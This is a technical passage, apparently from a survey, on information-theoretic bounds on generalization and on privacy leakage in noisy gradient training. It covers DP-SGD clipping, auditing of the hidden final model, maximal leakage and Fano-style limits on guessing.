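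The initialization also has to match the regularization, which is whatever keeps the parameters from drifting away. Harel and colleagues treat two cases. In one, the parameters start uniformly distributed in a box and cannot leave it. In the other, they start from a Gaussian of variance 1/λ, and training constantly shrinks them at a rate of λ/β. If some parameters have looser regularization than their initialization requires, the bound increases by an amount proportional to the number of such parameters.

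A restriction like this seems necessary for a bound that holds however long training runs. Without it, a flexible enough network would probably fit even random labels if trained for long enough, and its parameters would then contain a lot of information about those labels.

### Privacy when intermediate models stay hidden

Differential privacy researchers ask the same question about the worst case, comparing two datasets that differ in one record. Altschuler and Talwar (2022) proved in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, for some loss functions, the privacy loss eventually stops growing as training continues. They measure privacy loss by the Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and has a parameter α > 1. A larger α gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under one dataset than under the other. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the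 Rényi divergence is α times the KL divergence.

Their theorem is about convex losses, which have no separate valleys. It also assumes that no gradient is longer than L, that the gradient changes at a limited rate and that the parameters stay in a region of diameter R. If the noise added to the gradient has standard deviation σ, the privacy loss after T updates is, up to a constant factor and for a wide range of settings,

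(αL²/(n²σ²)) · min(T, Rn/(ηL))

The privacy loss from releasing only the final model grows with every update until the number of updates, T, reaches Rn/(ηL), and then stops growing. A matching lower bound confirms both the growth and the plateau.

The proof compares two runs on the two datasets. Both runs stay inside the region, so k updates before the end they are at most R apart, whatever happened earlier. The noise in the last k updates has to hide both this distance and the effect of the differing record. The differing record shifts each update by about ηL/n on average, and the privacy loss from a shift is proportional to its square, so the record contributes about k·(ηL/n)² over the k updates. To hide the distance, the proof divides it into k equal pieces and hides one in each update, which contributes k·(R/k)², or R²/k, in the same units. The two contributions are equal at k = Rn/(ηL),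 where the plateau begins.

On a convex loss, the same gradient step cannot move two points farther apart if the step size is not too large. If the curvature is at least κ everywhere, each step moves them closer together, and the plateau begins after about 1/(ηκ) updates, apart from logarithmic factors. But neural network losses have many valleys, and two nearby points on opposite sides of a ridge move apart. Altschuler and Talwar therefore thought that convexity was probably essential, and that any result without it would need new techniques.

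### Networks with non-convex losses

*Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) proved that a plateau exists without convexity, as long as the parameters stay in a bounded region. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, one step can multiply the distance between two runs by at most 1 + ηM. As in the earlier proof, the noise hides this distance, but any part that is still visible can now grow with each update. The result also extends to gradients that change more abruptly near some points.

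The plateau can be far too high to be useful. In full-batch training with 10,000 examples, η = 0.01, the noise of the worked example, and L, M and R all equal to 1, step-by-step accounting adds α/1,000,000 to the privacy loss at each update. For a convex loss, Chien and Li's formula levels off at about 2α, after 2 million updates. Without convexity, unhidden distance can grow by 1% per update, so the noise in the first hundred or so updates has to hide most of it. The formula levels off at about 5,000α, so step-by-step accounting gives a smaller value for the first 5 billion updates.

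For completely general losses, hiding the intermediate models cannot improve the privacy guarantee, as *It's Our Loss* proves with a counterexample. Its author, Annamalai, designed a gradient function that keeps a running total in the model's parameters. At each update, it reads the total from the current parameters, adds the evidence that the latest update gives about whether a certain record was in the data, and writes the new total into the next parameters. The final model therefore contains everything an attacker would have computed from the full trajectory. Attacks on models trained this way reached the theoretical limit. This does not contradict Chien and Li, because their bound depends on how abruptly the gradient can change, while the counterexample relies on a gradient designed to store this evidence.

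Ordinary networks don't store a history of their training steps, so researchers use audits to estimate how much the final model reveals. An auditor trains many models with and without a planted record and measures how reliably an attack can tell the two groups apart. The attack's success rate gives a lower limit on the true ε, and the theory gives an upper limit.

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) strengthened these attacks by planting gradients instead of records. The attacker chooses a sequence of gradients before training starts and sees only the final model. When the attacker put the largest allowed gradient into a single coordinate at every update, the audit matched the theoretical upper limit, so hiding the intermediate models gave no protection. This result agrees with the straight-line loss at the start of this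 section, where the signal is also the same in every update and nothing pulls the parameters back.

The results were different when the planted gradient entered only some of the updates, so that later updates could cover it with noise. An attacker who could also design the loss still reached the upper limit when batches were large compared with the noise. With small batches, even this attacker fell short. Cebere and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that hiding the intermediate models does help in non-convex training, though less than in the convex case. An audit cannot prove this, because a better attack might still reach the limit.

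*The Last Iterate Advantage* proposes an estimate that lies between the two limits. It treats the loss as linear, a case where the exact answer is known. The final model is then a sum of gradients and noise, and the attacker has to distinguish noise alone from the same noise plus the record's gradient multiplied by the number of updates that used the record. With random minibatches, this is harder than attacking the trajectory, because the attacker cannot look for individual updates in which the record seems present. With full batches, the record is in every update, so attacking the final model is no harder than attacking the trajectory.

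In that paper, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues tested the estimate on CIFAR-10 classifiers, training 512 models with the planted record and 512 without it for each experiment. None of the standard attacks exceeded the estimate. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language model on a dataset of conversations with batches of 2,048. The standard analysis gave ε = 8, the straight-line estimate gave 6.0, and the audit gave 2.1.

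The same paper includes cases where the estimate fails, so it is not a guarantee. In some, engineered data make the final model encode the whole trajectory, much as in Annamalai's construction. In others, a regularizer cancels slightly more of the noise than of the record's signal. These cases are artificial, but they show that a developer cannot rely on the lower estimate without knowing more about the loss.

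Standard privacy accounting still assumes that an attacker sees the model after every training step, because researchers do not know how to prove the guarantees without this assumption, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, October 2026) treats proofs about the final model as complementary to step-by-step accounting because those proofs rely on restrictive assumptions such as convexity.

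A developer who will publish only the final model can also design the algorithm for that case. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, draw a single random vector before training, add it to the gradient at every update and release the result after a fixed number of steps. They prove a privacy guarantee for this final model without adding up privacy losses over the updates. As the number of steps grows, the guarantee approaches the one for the exact minimum of the loss tilted by that vector. The proof covers models whose loss is curved in every direction, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. The guarantee requires the intermediate models to stay secret, because every update contains the same noise and an observer with three successive models could cancel it.

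## From leakage to the gap between training and test error

A model that contains little information about its training examples cannot do much better on them than on new ones. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, made this precise. Let I be the leakage of the released model about a training set of n independent examples. The average generalization gap is then at most

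√(2R²I/n)

in absolute value, where R is a constant that limits how much the loss varies from one example to another. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, R is 1/2 and the bound is √(I/(2n)). This covers the error rate, which counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

A model can have a small gap and still perform badly. A program that always outputs the same parameters has no leakage and no gap, but it does badly on both old and new examples. The goal is a low loss on new data, which is the training loss plus the gap. Xu and Raginsky point out that an algorithm generally cannot minimize both terms at once.

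### The condition on the loss

For a fixed model, the loss on a randomly drawn example is a random number. It is sub-Gaussian with constant R if, for every number λ,

average of e^(λ·(loss − mean loss)) ≤ e^(λ²R²/2)

A Gaussian with standard deviation R meets this condition with equality, so the condition requires very high and very low losses to be no more common than under that Gaussian. The same R must work for every model that training could produce.

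A loss that stays within an interval of length c is sub-Gaussian with R = c/2, whatever the distribution of the data. In the earlier example of guessing people's heights, the squared error for the guess w = 5 lies between 6.25 and 16, so R is about 4.9. That is about ten times the R for an error rate, so the same leakage allows a gap about ten times as large.

The loss in the theorem can differ from the one that training minimizes. Classifiers usually train on the negative log-probability of the correct label, which has no upper limit, while their users care about the error rate. Leakage depends only on how the program produced the model, so we can take R from the error rate.

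### Outline of the proof

Let g be the model's expected loss on new data minus its average loss on a set of n examples. The average of g is the expected gap between training and test error if that set is the training set, and zero if it is an independent set from the same population. Let P be the joint distribution of the model and its training set, and Q the distribution of the model paired with an independent set. The KL divergence of P from Q is the mutual information I between the model and its training set.

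Now multiply the density of Q by e^(λg) and rescale it so that the total probability is 1. Call the result Q′. From the definition of KL divergence,

I = D(P‖Q′) + λ·(average g under P) − ln(average of e^(λg) under Q)

The first term on the right is never negative. For the last one, the average loss over n independent examples is sub-Gaussian with constant R/√n, so the logarithm is at most λ²R²/(2n). This leaves

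λ·(expected gap) ≤ I + λ²R²/(2n)

Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2nI)/R gives the theorem. A negative λ gives the same limit in the other direction.

The published proof uses the average training loss instead of g and treats it as sub-Gaussian with constant R/√n even when the model is random. That does not follow if the possible models have different expected losses. Subtracting the expected loss first, as we do here, fixes this step without changing the result.

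The theorem can be fairly tight. Suppose a network memorizes completely random labels from ten classes, so its error rate is 0 on the training data and 0.9 on new data. Solving the bound for I gives a minimum leakage of 2n·0.9² nats, or 1.62 nats per example. The true minimum is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats per example, the information in one random label.

### Averages and single runs

The theorem is about an average over training sets and training noise, and a positive gap in one run could cancel a negative gap in another. Xu and Raginsky show that this hardly matters, because replacing I with I + ln 2 gives a bound on the average absolute gap. A guarantee for a single run is much more expensive. To keep the gap below α with a probability of at least 1 − p, they need

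n = (8R²/α²)·(I/p + ln(2/p))

examples. With a leakage of 250 nats and an error rate as the loss, 12,500 examples are enough to limit the average gap to 0.1. To be 95% sure that the gap of one run is below 0.1, the formula requires about a million.

Wang, Gao and Calmon prove a related theorem using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a loss between 0 and 1, their theorem replaces √(I/2) for each example with a quantity that is never larger and never exceeds 1. This helps with rare, large gradients. In the earlier case, where one gradient in a thousand is 100 times the noise's standard deviation, suppose each minibatch is a single example. The variance formula then gives 5 nats and so a gap of up to 1.58, while the total variation version gives 0.2, because it uses the average size of the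 deviation rather than the average square. But total variation has no chain rule like that of mutual information, so this result covers only training that uses each example once.

### The running example

With n = 10,000, the worked example leaks at most 250 nats in one pass through the data, so the gap in the error rate is at most √(250/20,000) = 0.11. After 50 passes, the leakage is at most 12,500 nats and the gap at most 0.79. The bound on the gap grows with the square root of the leakage bound, so a 50-fold increase in leakage raises it only about sevenfold. Bounding the leakage from each training example separately, as Bu and colleagues do, also gives 0.79, because every training example has the same bound of 1.25 nats.

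Whether 0.79 is vacuous depends on the task. With two equally common classes, random guessing has an error rate of 0.5, so a guarantee of 0.79 is useless even if the training error is zero. With ten equally common classes, guessing has an error rate of 0.9, so the guarantee can rule out a little. The bound exceeds 0.5 after 20 passes and 1 after 80.

The time-free leakage limit of Harel and colleagues gives a bound that does not grow with training. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the gap is at most

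√((β·L₀ + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where L₀ is the expected loss at initialization. With β = n = 10,000 and L₀ = 0.693, this is about 0.59 however long training lasts. It is the same formula as before, with 6,931 nats as the leakage and a small extra term for certainty. For 99% certainty, the extra term is only 4.6 nats. It is so small because their limit on the KL divergence holds for each training set separately and not just on average. The gap here is still an average over the training noise. A version for single runs replaces the expected initial loss with its maximum, which can be much larger.

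### Corrupted labels and 27 networks

Neural networks can memorize a training set even when many of its labels are wrong. The same network can reach perfect training accuracy with correct or wrong labels, but it does much worse on new data after training on wrong ones.

In 2021, Wang, Gao and Calmon tested whether their bound grows with the gap between training and test error. They took 5,000 training images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and changed the labels of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of them. They then trained small networks using SGLD, with minibatches of 500, until the training accuracy was 100%. On all three datasets, more wrong labels led to a larger gap and a larger bound at the end of training. The curves of the gap and the bound also had similar shapes during training.

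In another experiment, they varied the width of the networks, from 16 to 256 units per layer for MNIST. Both the gap and the bound were smaller for wider networks, whereas bounds based on the number of parameters would have risen. But to plot the bound on the same scale as the gap, they had to multiply it by 0.0007 for MNIST and SVHN and by 0.0009 for CIFAR-10, so it was more than a thousand times too large. For a gap of 0.1, the bound would have been above 100, though the gap cannot exceed 1.

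The very weak noise accounts for much of this. At the initial step size of 0.03, β was about 17 million, or 3,300 times n. At the 125,000·V nats per update calculated earlier, a V of 0.1 would give a bound of 3.5 after just one pass of ten updates. Because of the square root, cutting the bound a thousandfold through noise alone would require making β a million times smaller, even if V stayed the same. That would raise the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter from 0.00006 to 0.06 per update.

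They also trained 27 networks, one for each combination of three step sizes, three widths and three depths, and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the bound ranked them. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. On MNIST, the bound scored 0.50, against 0.25 for the incoherence bound of Negrea and colleagues. With no ties, those scores correspond to about 75% and 63% of pairs in the right order. On CIFAR-10, the bound scored 0.45.

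The bound ranked networks more accurately when only one setting changed. Among MNIST networks that differed only in width, it ranked every pair correctly (a score of 1.00). It scored 0.70 when only step size differed and 0.56 when only depth did. The incoherence bound scored 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, in the same order. The first bound's overall score of 0.50 suggests that it ranks networks less accurately when they differ in different ways, such as when one is wider and the other is deeper.

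### How a vacuous bound can rank models

Multiplying every bound by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. If every bound is 1,000 times the true gap, the ranking is perfect even though the bounds are too large to guarantee anything. In these experiments, every network had the same number of examples, minibatch size and product ηβ, so most of the differences between bounds came from the gradient variance summed over training. Wrong labels probably raise this variance because similar images then pull the parameters in different directions.

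A good ranking is weak evidence that leakage explains overfitting, because τ depends only on order and would not change if the bound were squared or divided by a million. Wang, Gao and Calmon cite earlier experiments that found a strong correlation between gradient variance and the gap without relying on any argument about information. Their own results support using gradient variance to compare similar networks, but a developer cannot use them to tell whether a particular network's gap is 1% or 30%.

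### Guarantees on small binary tasks

Harel and colleagues used much stronger noise and obtained non-vacuous guarantees. They split the ten classes in each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN into two groups of five and trained networks to tell the groups apart. In the table below, "limit" is the training error plus the 99% bound on the gap. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so a limit below 50% is informative.

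| β | MNIST: test error | Limit | Fashion-MNIST: test error | Limit | SVHN: test error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03n | 11.6% | 21.2% | 10.9% | 21.7% | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| 0.15n | 4.9% | 28.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% | 4.5% | 25.3% |
| 0.4n | 3.6% | 40.9% | 7.2% | 49.0% | 3.7% | 39.1% |
| 0.7n | 2.8% | 52.5% | 6.9% | 62.1% | 3.6% | 50.7% |
| n | 2.8% | 61.9% | 6.8% | 72.7% | 3.4% | 60.1% |
| No noise | 2.3% | none | 6.8% | none | not reported | none |

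The limits drop below 50% at β = 0.4n. For MNIST, this much noise raises the test error from 2.3% to 3.6%, and the limit is still 40.9%. Adding enough noise to lower the limit to 21.2% raises the test error to 11.6%, five times the error without noise. The tradeoff is better for Fashion-MNIST, where β = 0.4n raises the test error by less than half a percentage point, though the limit of 49.0% is barely better than guessing.

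A held-out test set gives much more precise information. With 10,000 test images, a standard inequality shows with 99% confidence that the true error is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the measured error. But a developer can calculate Harel and colleagues' bound on the gap before training, from β, n and the initial loss. The bound also applies to networks large enough to memorize their data. Harel and colleagues prove that networks with similarly restricted weights can still fit arbitrary labels on m points using a constant multiple of m parameters, so the weight restriction alone cannot explain the guarantee.

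The experiments used SGLD with finite steps, so the theorem's limits in the table strictly apply only to the continuous version of these runs.

### What the noise costs

These bounds are useful only if β is not much larger than the number of examples, n. With L₀ = 0.693, Harel and colleagues' bound is below 0.5 only if β is below about 0.72n, and a bound of 0.1 requires β = 0.029n. Halving the bound requires dividing β by four. The summed bound depends on β/n in the same way if the gradient variance and the total training time stay fixed.

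In Xu and Raginsky's analysis, β sets the trade-off between training loss and leakage. Suppose an algorithm should minimize its training loss plus 1/β times its leakage. They replace the leakage with the average KL divergence from a fixed reference distribution, and the best algorithm then samples from the Gibbs distribution. An extra nat of divergence is worthwhile only if it reduces the training loss by at least 1/β. At β = 10,000, that threshold is only 0.0001, so the algorithm can diverge far from the reference distribution.

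Noise also raises the training loss directly. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature a in some direction, the long-run variance of the parameter in that direction is 1/(βa). The average extra loss is ½·a times this variance, or 1/(2β), whatever the curvature. With d curved directions, the total is

d/(2β)

Harel and colleagues calculate this term for linear regression with Gaussian data and noisy labels. With n = 10,000 examples, d = 100 parameters, label noise of variance 1 and β = 1,000, the training loss rises from 0.495 to about 0.545. If d is much smaller than β and β is much smaller than n, the added noise raises the training loss only slightly and the bound on the gap is also small. These conditions require far more examples than parameters, which linear regression already needs to predict well without the added noise.

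Large neural networks often have more parameters than examples, so β cannot be both above the number of parameters and below the number of examples. The MNIST network in the table has about 365,000 weights and at most 60,000 training images. If every direction were curved, the formula would predict an extra loss of at least 7.6 at β = 0.4n, which would ruin the classifier, but the test error was only 3.6%. Either the loss is nearly flat in most directions, or training ended before the noise had spread fully along them.

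The gap can shrink without the test error falling. For Fashion-MNIST, the gap shrank from 4.3 percentage points without noise to 1.5 at β = n, but the test error was 6.75% in both cases, so the whole reduction came from a higher training error. Harel and colleagues see some value even in this, because on a problem that nobody can learn, noise keeps the training error high, which stops a developer from mistaking memorization for success.

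Sometimes noise does improve the model. In another of their experiments, the inputs were strings of 70 bits, and the label was the parity of three of them, meaning whether they contained an odd or even number of ones. With β of n² or more, the networks overfitted. Values of β between 1.5n and 12n gave better results on new data.

### Learners that must leak

The bound shows that low leakage is enough for a small gap. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2024) proves that low leakage is not necessary, using a simple learning problem. Each example z is a list of d numbers, each either 1/√d or −1/√d, as if set by flipping d coins with unknown biases. The model is a point w at most 1 from the origin, and the loss is the squared distance ‖w − z‖². The w with the lowest expected loss is the population mean.

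Any algorithm that learns this problem well must leak an amount that grows in proportion to d. To come within ε of the lowest possible loss using m examples, it must leak, for some choice of the biases, at least on the order of

d/(ε⁵·m⁶)

nats, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof uses a tool from research on privacy attacks, the fingerprinting lemma. If an algorithm estimates a coin's unknown bias better than a blind guess would, its estimate must be correlated with the observed tosses. Livni shows that such a correlation implies a minimum amount of mutual information. Each coordinate leaks a little, and the d coordinates are independent, so the amounts add up.

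The constant in front of the formula is tiny, around 10^(−29) in the proof, so the theorem shows how leakage grows with d but is little use for estimating the actual number of nats. For a direct calculation, suppose an algorithm averages 10,000 examples with a million coordinates each and adds Gaussian noise with about the same variance as the sampling error. Every coordinate then leaks about ½·ln 2 = 0.35 nats, for a total of about 347,000. But the gap between training and test error is only 2/m, or 0.0002, regardless of the number of coordinates. The loss lies between 0 and 4, so R = 2 is a safe choice, and Xu and Raginsky's theorem then gives a bound of 16.7 on the gap.

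More noise does not solve the problem. Enough noise to cut the leakage to 100 nats would add about 0.5 to the loss. If the biases are spread evenly between −1/3 and 1/3, ignoring the data and always choosing w = 0 would add less than 0.04.

In this problem, a smaller value of R makes the theorem's bound useful. For a fixed w, the loss varies only through the sum of many small independent terms, so R is at most 2/√d, or 0.002. The bound then falls from 16.7 to 0.017 and no longer depends on d. This value of R relies on the coordinates being independent, which a developer would have to know in advance. The leakage is unchanged, so the example still shows that a model can reveal a great deal about its data and generalize almost perfectly.

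Livni's result is consistent with the bounds for SGLD, which contain no explicit d. The bounds are correct, but in problems like this one, keeping the leakage low requires noise that grows with d, which raises the training loss. It is unclear how far this applies to neural networks. The MNIST results suggest that networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters can train with enough noise to give a guarantee, although the guarantees were weak.

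### Conditional mutual information

Xu and Raginsky's bound is useless when the leakage is infinite, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out for deterministic training on continuous data. Conditional mutual information, the measure behind Haghifam and colleagues' method for limiting double counting, avoids this problem. Write C for the information that the model gives about which of two candidate records training used in each of the n places. Steinke and Zakynthinou, who introduced this approach, proved that for a loss between 0 and 1 the gap is at most

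√(2C/n)

The argument resembles the proof above. For each pair, it takes the difference between the loss on the unused record and the loss on the used one. To an observer who has learned nothing from the model, a coin toss decides the sign of this difference, and its size is at most 1. The constant R is therefore 1 instead of 1/2, which doubles the bound for the same number of nats.

C never exceeds n·ln 2, so the bound is always finite and at most √(2·ln 2) = 1.18. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026) call such bounds "always non-vacuous" in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, but a bound of 1.18 excludes nothing for an error rate, because the gap between training and test error cannot exceed 1. In the worked example after 50 passes, ordinary mutual information gives a bound of 0.79, and this bound is lower only if C is below 3,125 nats.

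Other researchers changed the list of candidates. In the leave-one-out version, the observer has n + 1 records and tries to find out which one training did not use. This is easier to compute because there are only n + 1 possibilities instead of 2ⁿ. New work by Lu and colleagues puts both versions into one framework, which uses m unused records for n used ones and divides the whole list into blocks. One unused record gives the leave-one-out bound, while n blocks, each with one used and one unused record, give a bound based on pairs. As m goes to infinity, the result approaches the bounds based on ordinary mutual information, at least when the number of possible models is finite.

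They compare the versions on a case with a known answer. The data are tosses of a coin that comes up 1 with probability p, the model is the average of n tosses, and the loss is the squared error. The true gap is 2p(1−p)/n, which is 0.000048 for p = 0.4 and n = 10,000. The average leaks about 5.3 nats of information on the tosses, so Xu and Raginsky's bound is 0.016, more than 300 times the gap. The leave-one-out bound is about 0.58 and hardly improves with more data, because an observer who has all n + 1 tosses and the average of n of them can work out whether the missing toss was 0 or 1, and this reveals the same amount of information for any n.

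Adding more unused records makes it harder to tell which ones training used. In this example, the bounds of Lu and colleagues fall as m grows, toward the values from ordinary mutual information. Conditioning on candidates therefore prevents infinite bounds but is not always an improvement. The bounds that treat each example separately shrink only as 1/√n here, while the true gap shrinks as 1/n.

Other refinements show the observer only the model's predictions on the candidate records, or only its losses on them, instead of the parameters. By the data processing inequality, each reduction cannot increase the information. Lu and colleagues report that the most reduced version, which uses a binary form of the loss, can describe the gap exactly. However, the bound then applies only to that loss, whereas a bound based on the parameters covers any suitable loss.

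None of this settles Livni's open problem of whether any algorithm for this general class of convex problems can keep C well below √n and still learn at the best possible rate. A learner can keep C low by training on only √n of its n examples, which limits C to √n·ln 2. With n = 10,000, that means training on 100 examples, and the bound on the gap is 0.12 for any number of dimensions, but the model is only as good as one trained on 100 examples.

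## Average leakage and the leakage of a single record

Generalization depends on the leakage averaged over all records, and a small average can hide one person whose record is fully exposed. In the running example (η = 0.01, β = 10,000, minibatches of 100 and 10,000 training records), suppose that one record in 10,000 has a gradient of length 100 and every other record has a gradient of zero. The gradient variance v is then almost exactly 100²/10,000 = 1, and the leakage bound for one record, given the others in the batch, is

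ηβv/(4b²) = 0.0025 nats

When the unusual record is in the batch, it moves the parameters by 0.01 × 100/100 = 0.01, about seven times the noise's standard deviation. The KL divergence between the updates with and without this record is 0.01²/(2σ²) = 25 nats. The bound of 0.0025 nats is this divergence multiplied by the 1-in-10,000 chance that a record is the unusual one.

An observer who knows the other 99 records can almost certainly tell when the remaining record is the unusual one. The update typically multiplies the odds that it is by e^25, or about 72 billion, so odds of 1 in 10,000 become about 7 million to 1. Calculating the average more exactly would make the training look even safer, because the true mutual information is only about 0.001 nats.

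Average leakage is still the right quantity for bounding overfitting. One pass through the data leaks at most 25 nats, so the expected gap between the training and test error rates is at most 3.5 percentage points. Memorizing one record in 10,000 can lower the training error by at most 0.01 percentage points, even though all 25 nats are then about one person.

### Mutual information, maximal leakage and differential privacy

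Other measures of leakage do less averaging. One is maximal leakage, which Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2023) applied to noisy training in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage*. If p(y | x) is the probability density of output y when the data are x, the maximal leakage is

ln ∫ max over x of p(y | x) dy

For each output, the formula uses the data that make that output most likely, however rare those data are. If the output has the same distribution whatever the data are, the integral is 1 and the leakage is zero. Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information.

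A maximal leakage of *a* nats means that seeing the output can multiply an observer's overall chance of correctly guessing any fact about the data by at most e^*a*. In the example with one long gradient, the maximal leakage about a record is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because there are two possible gradients and the noise almost never makes them look alike. The chance of a correct guess can therefore at most double.

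Suppose the record contains one of 10,000 equally common diagnoses, and only one of them produces the long gradient. Without the update, an observer guesses the diagnosis correctly 1 time in 10,000. With the update, the observer recognizes that one diagnosis whenever it occurs and otherwise guesses among the other 9,999, which gives an overall success rate of 2 in 10,000. This is only double the original rate, even though the update reveals the diagnosis of every patient who has the recognizable one.

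A maximal leakage well below ln 2 rules out this kind of exposure. If it is 0.1 nats, an observer choosing between any two equally likely records is right at most 55% of the time.

Maximal leakage still averages over outputs. A program that publishes a patient's yes-or-no test result one time in a thousand, and otherwise publishes nothing, has a maximal leakage of ln 1.001, or about 0.001 nats. Differential privacy does not average over outputs, so the program satisfies it only if δ is at least 0.001.

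| Measure | Over the data | Over the outputs | Value for one record in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Average | Average | 0.001 nats |
| Maximal leakage | Worst case | Average | 0.69 nats |
| Differential privacy | Worst case | Worst case, apart from δ | ε = 54 at δ = 0.00001 |

Issa and colleagues show that maximal leakage, like mutual information, is at most the sum of bounds for the single updates. For a model with one parameter, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and gradients no larger than L, the bound for one update is

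ln(1 + 2ηL/(σ√(2π)))

For small steps, this bound on the maximal leakage is proportional to the shift ηL, not its square. If the largest shift is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the maximal leakage is at most 0.077 nats, while the mutual information is at most 0.005 nats. In Langevin training, taking twice as many steps of half the size therefore raises the sum of the leakage bounds by about 40%, as it did for uniform noise.

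The number of parameters also matters more in Issa and colleagues' formula than in the mutual information bound of Pensia and colleagues. For small steps, the formula grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With 1,000 parameters and no gradient longer than 1, it gives about 211 nats for one update of the running example, compared with 24 for the mutual information bound.

In return, maximal leakage gives much better guarantees for single training runs. Xu and Raginsky's formula requires about a million examples for 95% confidence that the gap is below 0.1 when the mutual information is 250 nats, but about 12,700 examples are enough when the maximal leakage is 250 nats.

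The best kind of noise also depends on the measure. Issa and colleagues find that uniform noise gives the lowest bound on maximal leakage for a given variance when the only limit on the gradient is a cap on each coordinate. But uniform noise is a poor choice for differential privacy, because if a record shifts one coordinate by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, 2.9% of the time the output would have been impossible without that record.

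### Why DP-SGD clips gradients

A developer cannot know in advance that the data contain no record with a huge gradient. This is why DP-SGD shortens, or clips, gradients to a maximum length C. Adding or removing one record then moves the center of the update's distribution by at most ηC/b, so the KL divergence between the update with the record and the update without it is at most

(ηC/b)²/(2σ²) = ηβC²/(4b²)

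This is the earlier bound for one example with C² in place of the variance v, and it holds for every record in every dataset. Replacing one record with another can move the center twice as far, which makes the bound four times as large.

The noise that DP-SGD adds to the summed gradients has standard deviation zC, where z is called the noise multiplier, so the bound simplifies to 1/(2z²).

In the example with one long gradient, clipping at C = 1 limits the leakage of every record to 0.0025 nats per use, the same as the average bound without clipping. Clipping also shrinks the unusual record's gradient to a hundredth of its length, so the model learns far less from that record.

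The worst-case bound also counts the predictable part of each gradient, which the variance leaves out. In the height example at w = 0, a cap of C = 5 leaves every gradient unchanged and gives a bound of 0.0625 nats per person, while the variance gives 0.0001. The clipping bound stays the same even when the model fits its data well and the gradients become small.

For DP-SGD, Wang, Gao and Calmon need the cap for the privacy guarantee but use the variance to bound the generalization gap.

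### How leakage limits guessing

Suppose a record contains a secret with M equally likely values, and an observer tries to guess it from the model. Fano's inequality limits the observer's success. In the form given in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019), the chance of a wrong guess is at least

1 − (I + ln 2)/ln M

where I is the leakage about the secret in nats, and ln M is the observer's uncertainty beforehand. For a ten-digit number, M is 10 billion and ln M is 23.0 nats. If the leakage is 2.5 nats, the observer guesses the number correctly at most 13.9% of the time.

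That limit is high because it has to cover every program that leaks 2.5 nats on average, including one that publishes the whole number 10.9% of the time and otherwise nothing. Ordinarily, a leak of 2.5 nats would narrow the candidates to a twelfth, leaving 800 million. If the maximal leakage were 2.5 nats, the chance of a correct guess would be at most 12 in 10 billion.

Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, replace ln 2 with the exact uncertainty about whether the guess is right and solve for the success rate numerically. This lowers the limit on the success rate from 13.9% to 12.5%, and the difference is much larger when the leakage is small. If 0.1 nats leak, an observer can guess the ten-digit number at most 0.6% of the time but can answer a yes-or-no question correctly up to 72% of the time. They conclude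 that the acceptable ε depends on how many values the secret could have, and that even a fairly large ε protects a long number well.

The analysis counts only exact guesses as successes, so an attacker who gets nine of ten digits right has failed, even though the tenth digit is then easy to find by trial and error.

For the record with the long gradient, the bound for one unclipped update is 25 nats. This is more than the 23.0 nats of uncertainty about a ten-digit number, so if the gradient depends on such a number, Fano's inequality doesn't limit the chance of guessing it. With clipping at C = 1, the bound after 50 uses of the record is 0.125 nats, and the chance of guessing the number is at most 0.7%.

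### A minimum reconstruction error

For images, a partial reconstruction can do as much harm as an exact one. Tan and colleagues' formula gives a minimum average error, but it requires the entropy of the data, which is hard to measure for images. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, October 2026) gives a way to estimate this entropy from a sample and calculate the minimum error before training starts.

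The analysis assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model, knows all the other training records and the distribution they come from, and can use any reconstruction method. It also assumes that the records are independent draws from that distribution. Subtracting the dataset's average from every image or removing duplicates would violate this assumption. If developers try several settings on the same private records, they must count the leakage from all the runs.

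To bound the leakage, they add up the KL divergences of the clipped updates, taking into account that the attacker does not know which updates used the record. If each record enters each batch with probability q, the KL divergence for one update is about

½·q²·(e^(1/z²) − 1)

when q is small and the noise is not too weak. In the running example with C = 1, z is 14.1 and q is 0.01, so 5,000 updates leak at most 0.00125 nats about a record. If the attacker knew which 50 updates used the record, the bound would be 0.125 nats, a hundred times as much. Keeping the batches secret helps much less when a record has a large effect. With C = 100 and the same noise on the parameters, it lowers the bound for one pass only from 25 nats to about 19.

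The entropy estimate takes two further steps. Pixels have a finite number of possible values, which makes their differential entropy minus infinity, so Bourne and Allison add Gaussian noise to the images, only in the analysis, and subtract its effect on the error at the end. They also mix the pixels with a rotation and divide them into small blocks, because estimating the entropy of a whole image would take far too many samples. They don't know which block the leaked information is about, so for each block they assume that all of it is about that block.

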